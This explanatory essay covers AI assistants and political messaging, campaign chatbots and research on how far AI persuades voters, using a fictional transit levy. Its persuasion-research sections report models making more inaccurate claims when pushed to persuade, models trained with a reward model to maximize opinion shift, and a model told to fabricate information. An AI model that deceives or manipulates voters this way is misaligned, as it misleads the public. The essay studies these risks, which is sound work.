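# How an AI Assistant Should Respond to Requests to Optimize Political Messaging for Mass Audiences

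## What campaigns ask an assistant to do

Political messaging is text, audio or images meant to change what people think or do about a candidate, party, ballot measure or public policy. Examples include television adverts, fundraising emails, leaflets and text messages sent the night before a vote. Campaigns have long paid people to write this material. In the past few years they have also begun to give some of the work to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer requests in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it.

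Many kinds of people make these requests. A first-time candidate for city council may write them alone. Party committees and advocacy groups have staff who write them, and many campaigns rely on consultants who serve several clients at once. Companies that sell campaign software build a model into their product, so the request reaches the model from another program. Private citizens want help with a letter to the local paper or a speech for a public meeting. An assistant usually cannot tell which of them is asking, since any of them might write "make this more persuasive."

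Voters in a fictional city will decide in November on a transit levy, a property tax increase that would cost the typical household about $90 a year for ten years and pay for more frequent buses and later evening service. Riders' groups and some downtown employers run the Yes campaign, and homeowners and some small businesses run the No campaign. A volunteer from each campaign asks an AI assistant for a summary of the transit agency's budget, a leaflet, and ten versions of a text message. Researchers call such requests, which differ only in the side they serve, paired prompts. If one volunteer regularly gets a lively leaflet and the other a weak one full of caveats, and no fact about the levy justifies the difference, the assistant has a partisan skew.

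### From research to reply

Campaigns can use an assistant's help well before anyone writes a slogan. Both levy campaigns have the agency's budget, a poll or two and notes from volunteers who have knocked on doors. An assistant can condense this material, pull out the figures that matter and look for patterns in what voters told the volunteers. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that strategists already use AI to interpret opinion data and to get a more detailed picture of different voters, and treats this as another step in polling's long shift towards data science. The main danger at this stage is error, because a wrong figure in an internal memo can end up on 30,000 leaflets. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) surveyed 213 of its members, and more than six in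 ten named unreliable output as a difficulty they had met.

Campaigns also ask an assistant to draft leaflets, speeches, radio scripts and emails. Joe Biden's 2024 campaign used AI to draft and analyse email copy, and Fortune (2024) reported that some of its experimental AI fundraising emails did better than the ones people wrote. Such drafting involves persuasion, meaning any attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices by communication, whether fair or unfair. Accounts differ on where persuasion becomes manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or otherwise bypassing their judgment.

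Once a campaign has one leaflet, an assistant can produce more versions at almost no cost. The Yes volunteer asks for the text in Spanish, then for a version that fits a phone screen, then for one aimed at students and another for night-shift workers at the hospital. These are all forms of tailoring, which ranges from translating a text to writing one for a single named voter. A human copywriter can also do this, but slowly and for a fee, and the fee used to limit how many versions a small campaign would order.

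Once a campaign has several versions of a message, it wants to know which works. The sound method is to show a message to a random group of voters, withhold it from another random group and compare their opinions afterwards. The difference is the message's persuasive effect. If 52 percent of the people who saw the leaflet support the levy and 50 percent of the others do, the effect is two percentage points. Many campaigns instead count clicks or donations, which costs less but doesn't measure changes in opinion. An assistant can plan the test, write the code and analyze the results. It can also play a voter and guess at the reaction, but that guess is a model's forecast and adds no new information about the city's residents. In the AAPC survey, 80 percent of consultants called it ethical to let AI test and optimize digital ads for persuasion or fundraising, and 7 percent called it unethical.

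Dividing the audience is a different sort of task because the assistant handles data about people. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide which small group or individual receives which message. The Yes campaign might want to reach renters who live near a bus line, while the No campaign might want to reach owners of expensive houses. Either could upload a voter file and ask the assistant to rank the people in it. Fortune reported that the Biden campaign used AI to model and build audiences, and by early 2026 small campaigns could buy something similar. The Orange County Register's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026) described one such product.

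Campaigns also need to send their messages. A plain chatbot cannot do this, but an agent, a model that can operate other software through several steps with little supervision, can schedule posts and send emails. In the AAPC survey, 13 percent of consultants actively used agents at work in March 2026, and another 26 percent had experimented with them. How messages are sent also affects who the public thinks is speaking. If the No campaign asks for forty letters in the voices of forty residents who do not exist, it is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the independent speech of many ordinary people. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Of the consultants surveyed, 91 percent thought it unethical to invent "typical supporters" with AI-generated words and faces without disclosing it, and 69 percent objected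 even with disclosure.

The last step, answering the people who write back, has changed most. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the opening text and the AI takes over when the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The texting company Convos coaches its clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its founders want that exchange to replace a block of information followed by a link, according to *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* in Campaigns & Elections. Some campaigns also use AI to answer voters by voice. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* reports that people who call the campaign of Vincent Orange, a candidate for mayor of Washington, D.C., hear his voice answer questions about his priorities.

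In all the earlier steps a person can read the assistant's work before a voter does, but when a bot talks with voters, nobody does. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting for progressive groups, told Javaid that a bot may give out false information, or that a mischievous voter may get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use those records to shape later messages.

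### Four meanings of "optimize"

In engineering, to optimize is to maximize or minimize a measured quantity. A volunteer who asks an assistant to "optimize this for a mass audience" has not said which of several possible quantities they mean.

Campaigns often ask an assistant to make their message clearer. The official ballot text gives the tax as a rate per thousand dollars of assessed value, and most voters would rather read "about $90 a year for a typical home". The assistant should check that the plain version is still true, since some owners will pay much more than $90.

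If the volunteer wants the leaflet to win more votes, whether an assistant should help depends on the method. It could drop the two weakest arguments and lead with the strongest, or it could claim that the bus network will collapse by spring, which nobody at the agency has said. Either change could raise support for the levy, so a test that measures only support would not distinguish between them.

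Tailoring messages to different audiences raises questions about personal data and consistency. The No campaign can reasonably talk to retirees about fixed incomes and to shopkeepers about commercial rents. It is harder to justify telling retirees that it wants the bus money spent on senior services while telling shopkeepers that it doesn't want the money spent at all. An assistant would want to know how the campaign identified these people and whether it would mind each group reading the other's leaflet.

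Sometimes a campaign that asks an assistant to "optimize" its messaging just wants to produce more messages cheaply, such as two thousand variants by Friday. Each variant may be accurate and polite, but the total number also matters, as do who appears to be speaking and whether a person will review the messages before they go out. An assistant that judges the texts one at a time will miss these factors.

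### Campaigns and AI in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns have used AI chatbots to text voters. The campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The resulting agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, and in some cases they try to change the voter's mind. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that local people do not want, but his campaign still used the chatbots. He said this was probably the campaign's most complicated decision.

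It is hard to say how many campaigns did this. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, with roughly half of them signed up by July, its chief executive told Javaid. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another firm in the business, said that 5 to 10 percent of recipients reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those continue for ten or more texts. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. These figures come from the sellers and measure engagement, not changes of opinion. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if recipients are talking to a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs the older texting platform Peerly, thinks a disclaimer helps a lot but still considers the whole practice unethical.

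Campaign finance filings are a second, limited source of evidence. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026) found $220.70 in payments to OpenAI from the committee of Melissa Chaudhry, a Democratic congressional candidate in Washington state, and $2,614 to Anthropic from a pro-gambling committee in Texas. Chaudhry's total is about the cost of a $20-a-month individual subscription for ten months, with sales tax. Such entries show that a campaign bought access, but not what it asked for. They also omit whatever its consultants bought on their own accounts, which may well be the larger part, since 82 percent of the consultants in the AAPC survey said their firms paid for AI tools.

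That survey is the best available picture of the professionals. The share who use AI every day rose from 34 percent in spring 2025 to 57 percent in March 2026, when it was 64 percent among Republicans and 49 percent among Democrats. ChatGPT led with 74 percent, while Gemini had 51 percent and Claude had 42 percent, up from 10 percent less than a year earlier. Respondents most often said AI had helped with office work, with 38 percent naming proposals and internal documents, 37 percent summaries of large amounts of material, and 34 percent brainstorming. Between 20 and 26 percent named copy for emails, texts and fundraising appeals in both years. A rule against mass-produced campaign copy would therefore leave most of the uses that consultants value untouched, although respondents were asked where AI had helped most, so their answers will have missed routine uses. They also chose to answer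 an invitation about AI, which probably tilts the sample towards enthusiasts. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals with the same weakness, in which 74 percent thought AI would be essential to compete within a cycle or two.

Some of the gap between the parties may reflect how openly they discuss their use of AI. Semafor's *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* describes Republicans as willing to use AI for almost anything in politics and to say so, and Democrats as uneasy and unwilling to discuss it. Policy also accounts for some of the gap. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

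### The layers behind an answer

When the Yes volunteer presses enter, what comes back depends on several things that the AI company set up beforehand.

A usage policy sets a company's rules for what customers may do with its models, and it binds the account holder. These policies differ between companies. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) restates its ban on campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whereas Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among legitimate requests and forbids deceptive campaigns. A behaviour specification separately describes how the model itself should respond. OpenAI's is the Model Spec and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks ChatGPT for help with a short speech, then pastes the text into a program that sends it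 to 50,000 phones. The volunteer may have broken the usage policy, even though the model did nothing its specification forbids.

A specification has no effect until developers train the model to follow it. A grader, which may be a person or another model, scores many sample responses, and developers adjust the model towards those that score well. Anthropic calls its version character training and rewards responses that reflect chosen values and traits, including equal depth and rigour for different political views. On its own site, it adds a system prompt, a standing instruction included in every conversation, with explicit directions on political neutrality. A company that builds a texting bot on another developer's model writes its own system prompt and may instruct the bot to speak for one candidate.

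Anthropic monitors use with classifiers, small models that flag possible violations, and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI staff also look for patterns of misuse, and the company can restrict or close accounts. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that the company was running an election "war room" in the last week of October 2026 to catch breaches of its terms. A company can also enforce its rules by phone or email. In 2023 the Washington company FiscalNote advertised a plan to apply ChatGPT to politics, then deleted lines from its press release and added a note that limited the use to grassroots advocacy. Semafor called it the first known instance of OpenAI policing how a customer advertised its technology.

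Companies combine these measures because, as Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, a written policy alone does little against a determined abuser. Combining them also affects how cautious any single answer needs to be. In one conversation, a model sees only a resident who wants a letter about the levy, while investigators can see that forty accounts opened on the same day each asked for one. A model that tried to detect such a pattern from a single conversation would have to turn away real residents, which is over-refusal, or declining requests that the rules allow. The reverse problem arises with models that anyone can download. When a campaign runs one on its own computer, there is no account to suspend and no company filter, so the model's training is the only safeguard.

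## How much AI-written political messages change opinions

How careful an assistant should be with a leaflet or a texting bot depends partly on how many minds either can change. Researchers have run experiments on ordinary campaign contact since the 1970s and similar ones on text from language models in the past few years. Campaign contact shortly before a general election persuades almost nobody, while a ten-minute chat with a model shifts survey participants' opinions by about ten points. Much of that difference probably comes from the setting rather than the model.

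### How a persuasion experiment works

Persuasion experiments assign people to groups at random because people normally choose what they read. A survey of people who had read the Yes leaflet would find plenty of support, since people who like buses are more likely to read about them. Researchers often give the control group something non-political instead of the message, such as a car insurance advert or a chat about another subject, so that both groups spend their time in a similar way.

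Random groups still differ by chance, often by more than most people expect. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, chance alone will often produce a gap of three points and occasionally one of six. Detecting a real effect of two points reliably takes about 10,000 people in each group. Researchers need fewer if they measure people's opinions beforehand and adjust for them, as most of the AI studies do. But a campaign that tests two leaflets on 200 people each and picks the winner is choosing almost at random.

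The size of an effect also depends on what the researchers measured. Some ask whether people support a policy and report the change in the share who say yes. Others ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. A ten-point rise in that average could mean everyone moved from 30 to 40 and still opposes the policy, or one person in ten went from total opposition to total support. Some figures cover all participants, while others cover only those who disagreed at the start, who have further to move.

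### What campaigns achieve without AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections, and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people choose in a general election was zero. For contact in the last two months, the earlier experiments found an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading was one in 175. Where the data allowed, these figures cover only people the campaign reached, so unopened mail and unanswered doors don't explain the small effects.

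Campaign contact many months before the vote did seem to persuade voters when researchers measured it immediately, by about two points on average, but the effect had gone when they measured again later. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by autumn voters have already absorbed the arguments they care to keep, and most of them decide by the party label beside each candidate's name.

Ballot measures have no party label, and the average effect across 23 estimates for them was 3.2 points. A mailing about a property tax measure, the closest match in the collection to the fictional levy, had an effect of 1.6 points. The two levy volunteers therefore have more to gain from a good leaflet than a candidate for Congress does in late October, and an assistant has at least as much reason to take care over a local tax vote as over a presidential race.

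Television adverts do little better than mail. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, showed 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people over 29 weeks. The average advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too little to distinguish from zero. The effects did not differ much between attack and positive adverts, swing and safe states, or Democrats and Republicans. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital adverts in a real election, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and again found a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

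*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The adverts varied in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of what makes an advert persuasive predicted this variation only weakly and only in some contexts. If a volunteer asks an assistant which of ten text messages will win the most votes, the assistant should say that it is very hard to tell by reading them. Campaigns that can afford to test their messages will find out, so experiments can increase the influence of money.

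### One message or a conversation

Voters can argue with a texting bot but not with a leaflet or an email. The largest study of AI persuasion tested both conversations and single messages. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, exchanged messages with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations had to last only two turns but averaged seven, or about nine minutes.

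Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models, instead of having a conversation with one. Conversations shifted opinions more than messages did, by 2.9 points (41 percent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) for GPT-4.5. That implies a shift of roughly 7 points for a message and 10 for a conversation.

Not every study finds this gap. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI message with customised and interactive ones on controversial American issues, and found that neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the generic text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies with such results were smaller than theirs, and a smaller sample can miss a difference of three points.

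A seven-point shift from a 200-word message is several times what most mailings achieve in the field. This doesn't show that GPT-4o writes leaflets several times better than a professional, because the experiment included no human-written message, and participants were paid to take a survey in which they saw the text and gave their opinion straight afterwards.

### AI against adverts, debaters and canvassers

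In a December 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbot conversations with voters during real election campaigns. They used 12 models, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbots were told to be positive, respectful and fact-based while arguing for one candidate. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 American election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

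The American figure is smaller than the other two, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that voters who already know what they think of Trump have little left to learn. Rand also said that about one in 25 American participants reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

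Waldron reports that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of traditional adverts in earlier elections. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object to this sort of comparison because the figure for human persuasion comes from other experiments with other participants. They tested a real campaign video and chatbots in the same survey. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people and assigned some of them to the question of whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo. Conversations with four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) raised it by 20.3 points on average.

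For their other issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect by reweighting an earlier study to match their participants. They arrived at 5.9 points for the advert, against 13.6 for the models. The immigration result is sounder, but even there the chatbot had a median of seven turns and about 600 words, far more than an advocate can say in a minute, so part of its lead may come from the longer exposure.

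In November 2025 they tested newer models on 6,157 more people, this time without a human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The models argued the assigned side in every conversation but one, in which Claude set out both sides. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. But each chatbot argued against what its participant already believed, so the liberal and conservative arguments went to different people, and the gap may be due more to the audience than to the models.

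*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers, a harder test than comparing them with adverts. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The participants did not know whether a person or a model was writing to them.

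| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. No individual human's estimated persuasive effect exceeded the AI average. However, the experiment favoured fast typists because it took place in text and nobody could paste in prepared material. The participants were also strangers to each other, and a friend or a neighbour at the door might be much more persuasive.

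These results all measure changes in what people say they think. In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. A campaign therefore can't assume that a message that changes opinions will also get people to vote, and a safety test that measures only attitudes could miss the messages that lead people to act.

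### What made the models persuasive

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. Larger models tended to be slightly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the developer's later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

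They also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to open models, and it raised a small one that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points. A campaign can download a small model of this kind and run it outside any company's controls.

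Changing only the model's instructions affected how persuasive it was. The researchers wrote eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction, as was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

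Giving the models personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also received details such as age, party and ideology. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The models could still respond to what participants said during the chat, so these figures measure only the effect of providing information in advance. Experiments designed to measure targeting test something somewhat different.

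Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable factual claims a model fits into a conversation explains much of this. Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per claim. In the later contest with debaters, the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it dropped from about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

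That result shows that volume matters, but it does not prove that facts are what persuades people, since a shorter and slower AI also has less room for explanation, examples and replies to objections. Chen and colleagues found evidence against the importance of facts. They gave their models the same fact-heavy prompt and found no overall advantage. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When they had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's opinions changed, but calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, were strongly related to it. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a phone call only to someone it has already persuaded. Still, a volunteer who asks for a more persuasive leaflet should not expect an assistant to have a reliable method.

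### Whether the facts were true

In the 2025 study, a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the researchers pushed for persuasion. For example, the fact-heavy prompt lowered the accurate share of one GPT-4o version's claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. It made about 22 claims per conversation in those conditions, and 30 percent of them, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. In the average condition, it made between five and six claims per conversation, and 16 percent of them, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

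In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand attributes the errors to a model running out of good facts when it is told to produce more and more of them. One of the experiments supports the view that the errors are a by-product and don't themselves add persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If this holds generally, an honest campaign with enough true things to say would lose little by using an assistant that insists on accurate claims, though a campaign with few true things to say would lose more.

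Readers are unlikely to catch the errors. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and how strongly participants felt that the other party had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Claims therefore have to be checked before the message goes out, and with a texting bot, only the model, guided by its instructions, can do that.

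Waldron reports that in all three countries in the Nature study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compared this with the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Whatever the cause, a conservative campaign that uses such a model without checking its claims gets less accurate messages and takes a larger risk of embarrassment.

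### From a paid survey to an election

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid, and usually saw no opposing message. In the Nature study they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some of them on guard. The immigration experiment gives a rough idea of how much the setting inflates the numbers. An ordinary campaign video moved opinion by 13.5 points, more than anyone would expect from showing it on television. Some of that is because the question was about a policy, without candidates or party labels, and some is because opinion was measured immediately. The chatbot moved opinion about one and a half times as much as the video, and that ratio is more likely to carry over to real life than the chatbot's 20-point effect, though only for voters willing to have the conversation.

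The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the debater experiments followed up with their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is evidence against the idea that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, but it is only about 15 percent of the effect reported in headlines.

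The levy shows what this means in votes. Suppose 100,000 people will vote and the Yes campaign's bot texts 60,000 of them a month beforehand. The number of votes it gains is roughly:

people contacted × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that lasts

If 8 percent of recipients reply and 15 percent of those continue, both within the ranges that Vector Political reported, 720 people have a proper conversation. If the bot raises support among them by ten percentage points, which is generous, the campaign gains 72 supporters that day and has about 29 left at the election. If the No campaign runs an equally good bot on half as many voters, it wins back about 14 of those, so the Yes side has a net gain of roughly 15 votes.

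A leaflet sent to the same 60,000 people, with the 1.6-point effect of the property tax mailing, gains 960 votes. About 190 remain after the same discount for fading, which may be too harsh, and after subtracting the effect of a No leaflet sent to half as many homes. The leaflet is less persuasive than the bot but gains far more votes because it reaches more people. Subtracting one side's effect from the other's is crude, since voters who hear both sides may discount both, and the effect of a text sent on the last evening has no time to fade. Even so, the bot would come out ahead only under very different assumptions.

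The assumption about reach is the most likely to change. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to persuade them to take part. If all 60,000 voters had a persuasive conversation with an assistant they already used, the same arithmetic would give 2,400 votes before any response from the other side. An assistant that favored one side when asked about the levy could therefore matter far more than one that helped either campaign write its leaflets. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

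The 2026 midterms ought to supply better evidence than surveys or sellers' counts of replies, but a proper field trial needs a lot of voters. In the levy example, the bot gains 72 supporters from 60,000 texts, or about one recipient in 800. To detect an effect that small, a campaign would need more than two million people in each group. It would do better to randomize only the voters who reply, so that the bot argues for the levy with some and just thanks the others and sends them a link. The expected difference between those groups is about 1.5 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 17,000 people in each. One city would have too few replies, but a firm that sends millions of texts a year could run the trial if enough of those voters also answered a survey a few weeks later.

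## When persuasion becomes manipulation

An assistant that declines to write manipulative messages needs a way to recognise them. It can't judge by how well a message works, since fair and unfair arguments can both win votes. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which takes away their acceptable options, but they have not agreed on how to define it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews nearly fifty years of attempts to define it and raises difficulties for all of them, including Noggle's own.

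### Four accounts

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising is the textbook example. If a message flashed too fast to notice could make people want a Coke, which it almost certainly can't, they would have no chance to weigh it. But very little in politics works like that, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip has often thought about it a good deal. A looser definition counts any influence that isn't a reason as manipulation, which is too broad. It would cover graphic films about texting while driving, and even wearing a suit to a job interview. Philosophers can exempt some appeals to emotion by treating them as part of good reasoning, but then they have to say which ones, which is close to the original question. Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, drops the idea of a bypass and holds that a manipulator needs the other person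 to think, and interferes so that the thinking goes wrong.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that includes lying but is broader. On this account, a manipulator tries to give someone false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters for the choice, or stir emotions that don't fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago does all three to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs, a fixation on a handkerchief and an unjustified, murderous jealousy. The account fits less well when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on, believes nothing false and gives in anyway. In 2025 Noggle answered that people who yield to such pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgment. Other philosophers doubt that all pressure works this way.

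Those who accept the trickery account also disagree about whose standards decide whether a belief is faulty. Suppose a volunteer writes a leaflet saying that the bus network is about to collapse, and sincerely but wrongly believes it. If manipulation means trying to give people beliefs that the speaker thinks are faulty, the volunteer is only mistaken. If the beliefs only have to be faulty in fact, the leaflet is manipulative even though the volunteer is sincere. An assistant can often check the claim but rarely knows what a volunteer believes, so the factual standard is the one it can apply.

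Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that concealment is essential to manipulation. They define manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", which works by exploiting weaknesses and need not involve any falsehood. One of their cases is a leaked Facebook document from 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, it described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. If an advertiser did use such knowledge, though, the advert could be entirely true and the teenager would still not know why it appeared that evening. Guilt trips and peer pressure are again the obvious counterexamples to this definition, since their targets usually notice them.

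The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. One of his test cases is a campaign advert that sets unflattering photographs of an opponent to frightening music while an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. The advert leaves viewers with a feeling about the opponent and very little to think about. This explains what is wrong with it better than concealment or false belief does, because the advert hides nothing and Sunstein stipulates that the quotations do not mislead.

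The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's definition hard to apply. A lawn sign that reads "Vote Yes" engages almost no deliberation, yet few people would say it manipulates the neighbours. Sunstein accepts that the word leaves the definition open and thinks it should, because some questions need more reflection than others. That is reasonable in a law article, but it means an assistant has to judge how much reflection is enough for each request.

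### One leaflet under four definitions

Suppose the Yes volunteer asks for a persuasive leaflet about the transit levy. The draft gives the cost as "25 cents a day for later buses" and tells the true story of a nurse, named and pictured, who waits forty minutes at an unlit stop after her shift. It warns, without any basis, "Vote no and the buses stop by spring." It ends, "Your neighbours are voting yes. Don't let them down," and a local poll does show a majority in favour of the levy. The campaign then decides to mail the leaflet only to people whose purchases suggest that they live alone and worry about crime.

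| Element | Bypassing reason (strict) | Trickery | Hidden exploitation | Too little deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents a day | No | Arguable | Arguable | Slightly |
| The nurse's story | No | No, if it is typical | No | No, if the cost appears too |
| Buses stop by spring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't let them down | No | If the guilt is undeserved | No | To a degree |
| Choice of recipients | No | If it causes undue fear | Yes | To a degree |

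The strict version of the bypassing account is no use here because it rules out none of the messages, not even the false warning. A voter who believes the buses will stop can reason soundly from that belief to a Yes vote. The other three accounts all rule out the warning and allow the nurse's story under fairly mild conditions.

The definitions disagree about the other cases. The daily figure is accurate, since $90 a year is about 25 cents a day, but it draws attention away from the $900 that the household will pay over ten years. It is trickery if the total matters enough to the choice, and it is hidden if readers don't notice that the campaign picked the smallest unit. The line about neighbours applies pressure openly, so Susser and colleagues' definition does not cover it. Noggle's does if a No vote is nothing to feel guilty about, though the Yes volunteer may sincerely think that guilt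 is warranted. Susser and colleagues' definition covers the mailing list, while Noggle's does not. Someone who sees only the leaflet would find nothing to object to, which makes the list the clearest example of hidden influence.

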